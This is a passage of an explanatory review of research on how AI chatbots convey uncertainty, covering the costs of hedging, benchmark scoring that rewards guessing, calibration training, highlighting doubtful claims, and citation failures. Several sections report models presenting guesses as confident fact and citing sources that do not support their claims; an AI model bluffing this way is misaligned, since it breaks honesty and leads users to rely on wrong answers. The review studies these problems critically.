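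The simulations were also poor at predicting how reliance differs between subjects, which a developer might find useful even without the exact rates. Phi-3.5 mini, playing different users, was off by an average of 17.2 points, and Mistral Small by 8.3. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with real people would give an error of about 3.5.

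This was not an exact replication, because the original researchers had not released individual players' choices or a record of which phrase went with which question. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They also used fairly small open models. The leading commercial models might do better, but until somebody shows that they do, developers will have to test hedges on people.

### What hedging costs

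One objection to hedges is that they irritate people and make them reject good answers. There is some evidence for both. In *Rel-A.I.*, 74% of players were willing to work again with the agent that usually sounded confident, but only 40% with the one that usually sounded unsure. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the *Rel-A.I.* researchers, reports that people who rate text for training models are also biased against expressions of uncertainty, and traces models' overconfidence to training on their ratings.

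But both experiments used far more hedging than a good system would need. The unsure agent in *Rel-A.I.* never sounded certain, and Kim's system hedged half of its answers whether or not they were right, so neither experiment shows how people would feel about a system that hedged only its most doubtful answers. Impersonal hedges did not lower willingness to use Kim's system (3.36). Some loss of enthusiasm was also reasonable, since the system was wrong half the time.

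When the system's answers were right, first-person hedges led to a modest loss of 3 correct decisions per hundred answers, and impersonal hedges led to a loss of 12. People also took longer over hedged answers, by about 11 seconds in the first-person group (not a significant difference) and 23 seconds in the impersonal group. An extra half a minute is reasonable for checking a medical claim, but it would be a nuisance on every one of twenty trivial questions. Both the errors and the delays decrease if the system hedges fewer right answers.

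Hedging also affects companies and readers differently. If people prefer a chatbot that always sounds sure, a company whose chatbot hedges honestly may lose customers to one whose chatbot doesn't, even though its users make better decisions. That would help explain any reluctance among companies to add hedges, but it isn't evidence that readers are better off without them.

The hedges in Kim's experiment and in *Rel-A.I.* were also vague. From "I'm not sure, but", readers can't tell which part of the answer is doubtful or what they should check. A hedge that specifies the exception, as in the longer reply about the housing allowance, should lead readers to reject fewer right answers. A useful next experiment would compare the two kinds of hedge directly.

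## Training models to word their confidence accurately

Hedges help readers only if a model hedges more often when its answer is wrong. Models do this only weakly when nobody asks how sure they are. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 75.3% of the wrong answers came without a hedge. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, someone judging by the wording alone could pick out the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

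The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, they replaced a question that named Geronimo with "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time. When they answered instead, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or missing information.

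These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers told the models to answer concisely, which discourages qualifications, and did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. The hedges were informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Judging by Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges do more good than harm when 64% of the hedged answers are wrong, but the models used too few.

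### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model gets the best score under this rule by always guessing. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

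Developers use such scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release, so they can unintentionally favour models that present guesses as fact.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the penalty for an error should be *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects this many points from answering:

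*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should respond "I don't know". At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, o4-mini would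 average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the models were both instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini (21.8% compared with 20.2%), so its accuracy had been lower because it declined so often.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table shows the average points per question with and without this check.

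| Model | Ordinary scoring, no check | Ordinary scoring, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each error lost a point and the instructions said so, the check raised every score. The models were still overconfident. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty for an error is of limited use if the model misjudges how likely it is to make one.

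The argument shows that accuracy scores reward bluffing, but not how much of models' overconfidence those scores cause. GPT-5-mini is something of a counterexample, because OpenAI, which employed three of the four researchers, released it even though it has a lower accuracy score than o4-mini.

The scheme also covers only the choice between answering and declining, so the longer reply about the housing allowance, which begins "Probably not", would count as an answer like any other. Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess" too. They acknowledge that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be.

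### What raters prefer

Preference training probably adds to the overconfidence, because raters tend to mark down hedged replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to get higher predicted ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how the reward model can pick up the raters' bias. If raters saw the two replies about the housing allowance and couldn't check the rule, many would presumably choose the flat one because it is short and clear.

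There is some evidence that a model's confidence becomes less accurate at this stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning (training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely). The probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well before this training and less well afterwards. The charts cover only one old model and can't separate the effect of raters' preference for confident answers from that of the rest of the training. Abandoning preference training could also make answers worse, because preference training reduces some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions.

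### Measuring calibration

To know whether training has helped, researchers need to measure how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, usually with expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 70% of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 55% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

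As with the system that tossed a coin, a score of zero doesn't make a model useful. The model here got 64 of its 100 answers right. If it stated 64% confidence in every answer, its error would fall to zero, but readers could no longer tell which group of answers was more reliable. If it stated 70% for the first group and 55% for the second, its error would also be zero, and readers could still tell the groups apart.

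Careful studies therefore also report discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 56% figure for unprompted hedges measures this ability.

### From a number to a phrase

Even a chatbot that can calculate its confidence has to express it in words, because a percentage after every sentence would be tiresome to read. Some institutions define such words numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. Readers who don't know the scale have to rely on their own sense of the words.

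Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine language models could use a scale with the same seven phrases, from "virtually certain" down to "exceptionally unlikely". They gave each model simulated forecasts, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities, about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurant meals. The model had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another, from a separate list, for how certain the forecast was.

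The models usually chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but their phrases did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers. They were worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the summary figures, so that they had no statistics to calculate, did not solve the problem.

The results for certainty may be slightly unfair, because the researchers marked models down for leaving phrases unused even though the widest forecasts had a spread (standard deviation) of only about seven percentage points, which is too narrow to call "completely uncertain". Most of the models were also small, although GPT-5.4 was among them. When the number is already available, this step doesn't need a language model, because ordinary software can look up 0.93 in a table and return "very likely" every time.

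The phrases that a model produces by itself are harder to interpret. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled 115 phrases to which people had assigned probabilities in earlier research. The values run from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite", and each is based on an average of 336 ratings. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases in their answers, and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right.

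The values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. Models often used "possible" when they were considerably surer than a person who chose that word would be. A reader who took the word in its usual sense would doubt the answer too much.

Duan and colleagues work out a separate set of values for each model. Their method fits each phrase's value to how often the answers containing it were right, using many answers. Because some phrases are rare, it also moves the values of phrases with similar meanings closer together. This estimates a model's confidence about as well as methods that need several answers to every question. The public can't be expected to learn a different set of values for each chatbot, but software could use them to automatically replace a misleading "possible" with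 "probably".

That would work only if each phrase had a stable meaning for the model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times and measuring how often its replies agreed, then averaged this confidence for each phrase.

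On new questions of the same kind, these averages missed the model's internal confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On different kinds of question, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The phrases also corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so a change of phrase gave a reader little information. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but often mainly because their internal confidence was highest when they did not hedge. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

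A dictionary for one model might therefore need separate entries for medicine, law and mathematics. This makes it more attractive to train the model to produce an accurate confidence number and leave the choice of phrase until afterwards.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, take this approach. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. Their method rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its internal confidence, and gives it extra credit for judging correctly how well it has done so. It works as follows:

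1. The researchers train the model to follow each sentence of a reply with a score from 0 to 1. They make the examples by sampling 21 replies to a question, keeping the first and scoring each of its sentences by how far the other 20 agree with it.
2. The model answers questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions that includes many obscure people and works. It then rates how well the wording of each answer matched its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 examples it rated highest and the 1,000 it rated lowest.
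3. For each of these questions, the model generates 32 replies with scores. Another language model checks how far the replies agree with each sentence, and the level of agreement serves as the internal confidence.
4. Each sentence earns 1 minus the square of the gap between its score and the internal confidence. If three-quarters of the replies agree with a sentence, a score of 0.80 earns 0.9975 and a score of 0.95 earns 0.96. This reward has a weight of 12. Getting the answer right has a weight of 1, as does stating confidence that matches whether the answer was right. There are also rewards for correct formatting.
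5. The model predicts how well its own scores match its internal confidence. If its scores are better than the average for that question, an accurate prediction can double the credit for them.
6. Software adjusts the model so that replies with above-average credit become more likely and the others less likely. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat with more questions.
7. After training, a separate language model rewrites each reply. It receives a list of hedges that suit each score, along with a description of the desired style, and replaces the numbers with words.

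Suppose that half of the sentences in a good reply have scores close to the internal confidence. The model's credit doubles if it predicts half, and is still multiplied by 1.84 if it predicts 90%. Since even a poor prediction reduces the credit only slightly, part of the method's benefit may come simply from giving good replies more weight.

The researchers tested the trained models on ten sets of questions in subjects including science, mathematics and trivia. They measured how closely each model's stated confidence matched its internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is what a model would get by stating confidence at random.

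| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

After training, these small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), which were told to hedge precisely but had no special training. Turning the numbers into words lost very little. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Ordinary reinforcement learning was less dependable. It left Qwen slightly worse than before and often produced gibberish, which extra penalties did not stop.

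Liu and colleagues overstate how well the method transfers to new tasks. They emphasise that the reinforcement learning used only PopQA and the gains appeared on all ten sets. But the examples in the first step included 200 questions from each set, with the correct confidence scores, so none of the tasks was entirely new to the models. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more convincing, and the method also worked when the researchers replaced PopQA with other training questions.

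A more important limitation is that internal confidence here means how consistent the model's answers are. Suppose a chatbot learned an old version of the housing allowance rule and answers "16 hours" every time. The method would train it to sound sure of that wrong answer. Consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, so the method should still help on average. But Llama's internal confidence matched its accuracy better after ordinary reinforcement learning, where the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20, than after the new method, where it was 0.26.

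Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from an earlier training method in about 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But people may like a hedge without using it well. An experiment like Kim and colleagues', with some right answers and some wrong, would show whether the new hedges help people decide which answers to accept.

### Fine-tuning on past accuracy

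A slightly older method trains models for accuracy as well as consistency. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples. All three had worked on the earlier study that measured the gap between readers' confidence in AI answers and the models' own.

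The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each training question several times, and noted the most common answer and how often it came up. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers that came up in eight out of ten attempts were right only 60% of the time, the training example would pair the common answer with a confidence of about 60%, not 80%. Repeated sampling is needed only during training, so the finished model can state its confidence along with a single answer.

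Before fine-tuning, both models gave nearly every answer a confidence of around 85% to 95%. Afterwards they used a wider range. On three sets of questions similar in kind to those used in training (academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia), GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell by an average of 0.57. The difference between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones also became clearer.

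The largest gain was on school mathematics, where the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. For an overconfident model, an error of 0.75 means that at most a quarter of its answers were right. That is surprisingly poor for GPT-4.1-mini on such problems, presumably because it had to answer without showing any working. After training, the model's stated confidence was a much better guide to how often it was wrong. Accuracy barely changed on any of the sets, as one would expect, because the researchers trained the models on their own most common answers, whether or not these were right.

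The improvement was smaller on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, which were not part of the training. The method is prone to this because an answer that comes up eight times out of ten might be right 60% of the time in trivia but 85% of the time in law. A model that learned the trivia figure would understate how likely its legal answers were to be right. The service that runs GOV.UK Chat, for example, would need to check any such confidence scores separately for tax, visas and benefits.

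Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether models could pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training models to make this comparison did not reliably make their stated confidence in single answers more accurate, or vice versa, but training on both tasks together brought broader gains. Each kind of training seems to have mostly taught the model to do one task well, not to assess its own knowledge in general.

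### What accurate wording can't provide

Even a perfectly calibrated model could fail the housing allowance claimant. If the 18-hour rule holds for nine claimants in ten, a chatbot that told all ten "I'm 90% sure that you'll keep your allowance" would be calibrated, but the one who recently resigned couldn't tell that she was the exception. Both training methods reward a model only for stating its confidence more accurately, not for mentioning the rule on resignations.

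People can also misread accurate wording, since they differ in what they mean by "likely", and readers of Japanese discount hedges more than readers of English do. Liu and colleagues' final step could help, because a company could change the list of hedges for each language without retraining the model. But all their tests were in English, and somebody would still have to find out how readers of each language understood the new hedges.

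Training also cannot determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this threshold *t*, and it depends on how much harm an error would do. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A benefits office might reasonably set a high threshold for questions about eligibility and a low one for questions about opening hours. Choosing these thresholds means deciding how many people should get a wrong answer so that others can get a quick one. A public body should make that decision openly rather than leave it to the model's training.

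Good calibration doesn't make a chatbot accountable either, since the claimants it misinforms still have nobody to appeal to. A stated percentage might even make matters worse, because a claimant could take it to mean that someone has examined her case and worked out her chances, when it only describes how often the model is right about questions like hers.

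## Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A confidence percentage for a whole answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. Designers have tried attaching scores or coloured highlights to individual claims or words, and some have removed doubtful claims before anyone reads them. In experiments so far, more detailed marks have changed how people check answers but have not clearly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

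### One sentence marked three ways

*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares the options using a reply with one error: "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." She won the physics prize in 1903. The table shows how software might score the sentence, from 0 (no doubt) to 1 (the most doubt).

| What the software scores | Scores for the Marie Curie sentence |
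|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0.52 |
| Each claim | "Polish physicist" 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12, "1901" 0.81 |
| Each word | A score for every word, even "was" and "a", with a moderate score for "physicist" |

A reader can tell from the single score that something may be wrong, but not what. The claim scores show that the year is the doubtful part. The word scores are harder to use. "Physicist" is correct but gets a moderate score because another word, such as "scientist", could easily have appeared in its place.

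Some errors show only when claims are compared. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to highlight anything that seemed doubtful in long answers and explain why, before designing a system for checking such answers. One reader noticed that an answer said something was observed in 1054 but later said it was first detected in 1968. Neither date looks odd by itself, so a useful mark would have to link the two sentences.

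### Where the scores come from

The word scores that take the least computation come from the probability a model gives each token. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) subtract the geometric mean of a word's token probabilities from 1. If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the doubt score is 0.4. But a low probability may mean only that there were many ways to phrase the sentence, and a model that has learned a false date may give it a high probability.

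Software can also ask the model how sure it is, but models tend to overestimate their own accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model whether its own claims were true, it answered "True" for 93.8% of them.

A third source is repeated sampling, which Liu and colleagues also used to estimate internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 extra replies to each question, and another model judged whether each reply supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the original answer. If *s* replies support a claim and *c* contradict it, its doubt score is *c*/(*s* + *c*). A claim that 12 replies support, four contradict and four do not mention would score 0.25.

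Because generating so many replies takes a lot of computation, the researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to predict these scores from the model's internal numbers during a single reply. The probe adds less than 3% to the time a reply takes, but outsiders can't use it on a model whose internals are private.

Consistent answers can still be false. Five people checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources and found that 18.6% were wrong. Software that marked every claim whose sampling score was at least 0.5 would mark 291 claims, of which about 226 were wrong and 65 right. It would miss about 147 wrong claims, or two in five of all the errors, mostly because the model had repeated the same falsehood in every reply.

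### An experiment with three levels of detail

Villavicencio and colleagues tested all three levels on 192 American adults, almost all of whom had a university degree. As in Kim and colleagues' study of hedges, participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time, and they could open its links or search the web.

One group of 48 saw no marks. Another saw a red bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw doubtful words shaded red and could choose how doubtful a word had to be to be shaded.

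| Marks shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Relations | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Marking doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often (odds ratio 1.62, after allowing for differences between people and between questions). Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, much as it did with the warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation for this surprising result is that most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks reliable. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

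The diagram did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, by 0.4 standard deviations. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking and so saw less need to look elsewhere.

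Most of the searches the diagram group skipped may have been unnecessary. The group ran searches for 34% of the wrong answers, which matched the unmarked group's overall rate, but for only 16% of the right ones. Even if the diagram did direct their searches better, it didn't lead to more right answers.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Poor scores may be part of the reason, since the researchers left the model's overconfident estimates uncorrected to reflect current practice. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the word scores came from token probabilities and the others from the model's own reports, and each level had a different visual design. The researchers defend this as realistic, because each level needs its own method, but a different diagram or better word scores might have produced different results.

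### What people take "confident" to mean

People disagree about what simpler labels mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during their interviews.

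The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer. It was about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence (a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence), while the others had only source icons or nothing.

Warren and colleagues marked both right and wrong answers as high- or low-confidence, so the markings contained no information about which answers were right. People still rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so the markings affected people's judgments as much as whether the answers were right.

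Both effects were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. Correctness had a much larger effect. Trust rose by 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones, and it fell further when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that it is safer for labels to err on the side of caution. That may protect the chatbot's reputation, but overcautious labels have the same drawback as needless hedges.

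The experiment recorded only people's opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether the labels would change what people did next. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, looking things up online was among the most common ways to check an answer, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common.

### Helping people choose what to check

U-Lens, the system that Mei and colleagues built, marks doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations in a long answer and lists them with the most doubtful first. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example by searching the web or asking another model. U-Lens scores single words, sentences and passages with a formula that the researchers fitted to 7,059 pieces of text, which an AI model had labelled using web searches.

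Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, they had to check five statements and then write a note for a teammate who would use the answer.

Participants finished in 22 minutes on average with U-Lens, compared with 29 minutes with the simpler display. They also spent fewer of their five checks on statements that contained no error, averaging 0.13 with U-Lens and 1.75 with the simpler display. Their notes for the teammate scored 3.59 out of 5 with U-Lens, compared with 2.75. They chose the system's main suggested action in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not follow it blindly.

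After checking, participants correctly judged whether a statement was right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of only 18 people could easily miss a real improvement. U-Lens also differed from the simpler display in several ways, so we can't tell whether the finer marks, the ranking or the explanations saved the time. Everyone had to make five checks, so we also can't tell whether people would check less if they had the choice, as they did with the diagram.

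Six of the 18 people were concerned that working faster had left them with a poorer understanding of the answer. One said they had given the unmarked parts little attention, while another spent extra time looking for problems that the system had missed.

### Leaving doubtful claims out

When a system marks the doubtful parts of an answer, the reader still has to sort good claims from bad. Participants in an earlier study of AI-written code wondered why a system would highlight its own mistakes instead of removing them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested removing the doubtful parts, with 148 employees of one company as participants.

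Participants imagined that they were journalists and read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong, and human checkers had already identified the errors. One group read the original text. A second group saw the doubtful parts highlighted, and a third saw the reliable parts highlighted. For the last two groups, the researchers hid the doubtful parts. "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" became "He studied architecture [..]" for one group and, for the other, a vaguer sentence in which he moved "to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia page to check.

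| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People who read the text with the doubtful parts hidden trusted the AI more than any of the other three groups did, which was reasonable because the errors had been removed. They also judged more statements correctly than people who saw the doubtful parts highlighted, although their lead over readers of the original text was not significant. They did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete.

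This is a good argument for omission when the system knows which claims are false. A reader gains nothing from a false date, even if it is marked in orange. But the test also favoured omission in a way that real use would not. The statements participants judged came from the original biographies, and the shortened ones kept every true fact and no false ones. A participant who read a shortened biography could have scored perfectly by accepting the statements that appeared in it and rejecting the rest.

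Real scores are much less accurate than the human checkers. When Zhang and colleagues used their probe to discard the most doubtful fifth of 2,000 claims, the share of wrong claims among the rest fell from 18.6% to 10.5%. The discarded claims included about 204 wrong ones and 196 right ones, so a reader of the shortened text would see fewer errors but wouldn't know which true claims were missing. Do and Geyer acknowledge that wrong estimates could hide valuable information, and their conclusions exclude high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

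Suppose the system in the housing allowance example is unsure about the exception for people who recently left a job. If it drops that sentence, the longer reply becomes much closer to the flat one, and the claimant who resigned loses the only warning that applied to her. Making the sentence vaguer would work better here. "There may be an exception for people who recently left a job" omits the doubtful six-month limit but still lets her know what to ask about. But few readers of a biography would miss a doubtful year. A sensible rule would be to omit doubtful details that nothing else depends on and keep any doubtful condition that could change the answer.

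Do and Geyer suggest a compromise in which readers can reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it. A careful reader could then see what the system left out, but probably few people would look, since many rarely open links.

### When people trust the marks too much

People can come to treat any of these displays as an authority. A doubt score is itself an AI output and can be wrong, but people may assume it reliably shows where the system makes mistakes. They are then likely to trust whatever it leaves unmarked. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect, in which warning labels on some content lead people to think unlabelled content is more accurate than it is. A participant raised the same worry about *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights possible fallacies in online texts. One U-Lens user said of a factual error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would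 verify that sentence".

Readers can reasonably trust unmarked text somewhat more than marked text. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 8.6% of the claims below the 0.5 threshold were wrong, compared with 78% of those above it. But it would be a mistake to assume that somebody has checked the unmarked claims, and an 8.6% error rate may be far too high for a question about a drug dose.

Designers could make this mistake less likely by stating the error rate beside the answer: "In our tests, one in twelve unmarked claims was wrong." They could also explain what a score measures. "The model gave the same answer 19 times out of 20" sounds less impressive than "95% confident" and is harder to confuse with a check against an outside source. *Iffy-Or-Not* proposes moving its summary to the end, so that people read the text before they see any highlights, but warns that by then they may have formed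 beliefs that are hard to correct.

Readers are most likely to assume that unmarked text has been approved when they already trust the publisher. If the Housing Office's chatbot shaded only "18 hours" in amber, a claimant could easily conclude that the Office had approved the rest of the sentence, including "you will keep your housing allowance".

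## Citing sources in AI answers

With highlights and scores, readers have to rely on the system's own estimate of where it is wrong. A citation gives them something outside the system to check. If a chatbot links its 18-hour figure to the Housing Office's guide, the claimant can judge the guide instead of the chatbot, so the chatbot needs no authority of its own on the subject. In the same way, a library user can trust a leaflet without asking whether the librarian understands benefits.

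Citing a source works only if the source exists, supports the sentence that cites it and is a good source for the question. The reader also has to open it, because a wrong citation usually looks like a right one. Tests have found that AI answers often cite sources that don't support them, and that most readers don't open the sources.

### How often citations fail

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

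"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the assistants' answers to news questions. These answers cited no source, made claims about sources that nobody could verify, or included links that didn't support the text. The rate varied widely, from 72% for Gemini to 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%.

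Only 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, so at least 11% had a significant sourcing problem without a significant accuracy problem. A careful reader who followed the link in one of those answers might have rejected a correct claim. Bad citations can therefore lead readers to rely on AI answers too little as well as too much.

The test may not represent ordinary use, because each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists may also have been biased, because they were judging how AI companies treated the work of their own employers, who are campaigning for more control over it. But bias would have little effect on how they judged many of the faults, such as a link to the wrong page.

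On the BBC's own questions, the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The German broadcaster DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the test on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so those results may be a poor guide to current models. Better links wouldn't solve every problem. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes more recent audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

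### A citation for the opposite claim

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, give an example of an AI answer that cites a real source that doesn't support it. In January 2024 they searched Google for "government policy to fight inflation". The AI summary included increasing government spending and cutting tax rates, which tend to push prices up and so would normally make inflation worse. The summary cited "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", an article about the opposite problem, a general fall in prices.

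The article exists and concerns economic policy, and it may well be right that these measures help against deflation. Software that looked only for shared words would probably find "government", "spending" and "tax" in both texts and accept the citation, but a reader could spot the mistake from the title alone.

Li and Aral later showed this answer to people with and without its links, and those who saw the links trusted it significantly more.

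Another answer they collected recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. This error could have done more direct harm, because a 40-year-old could have concluded that the advice didn't apply to them, and the link would have made that conclusion look well founded.

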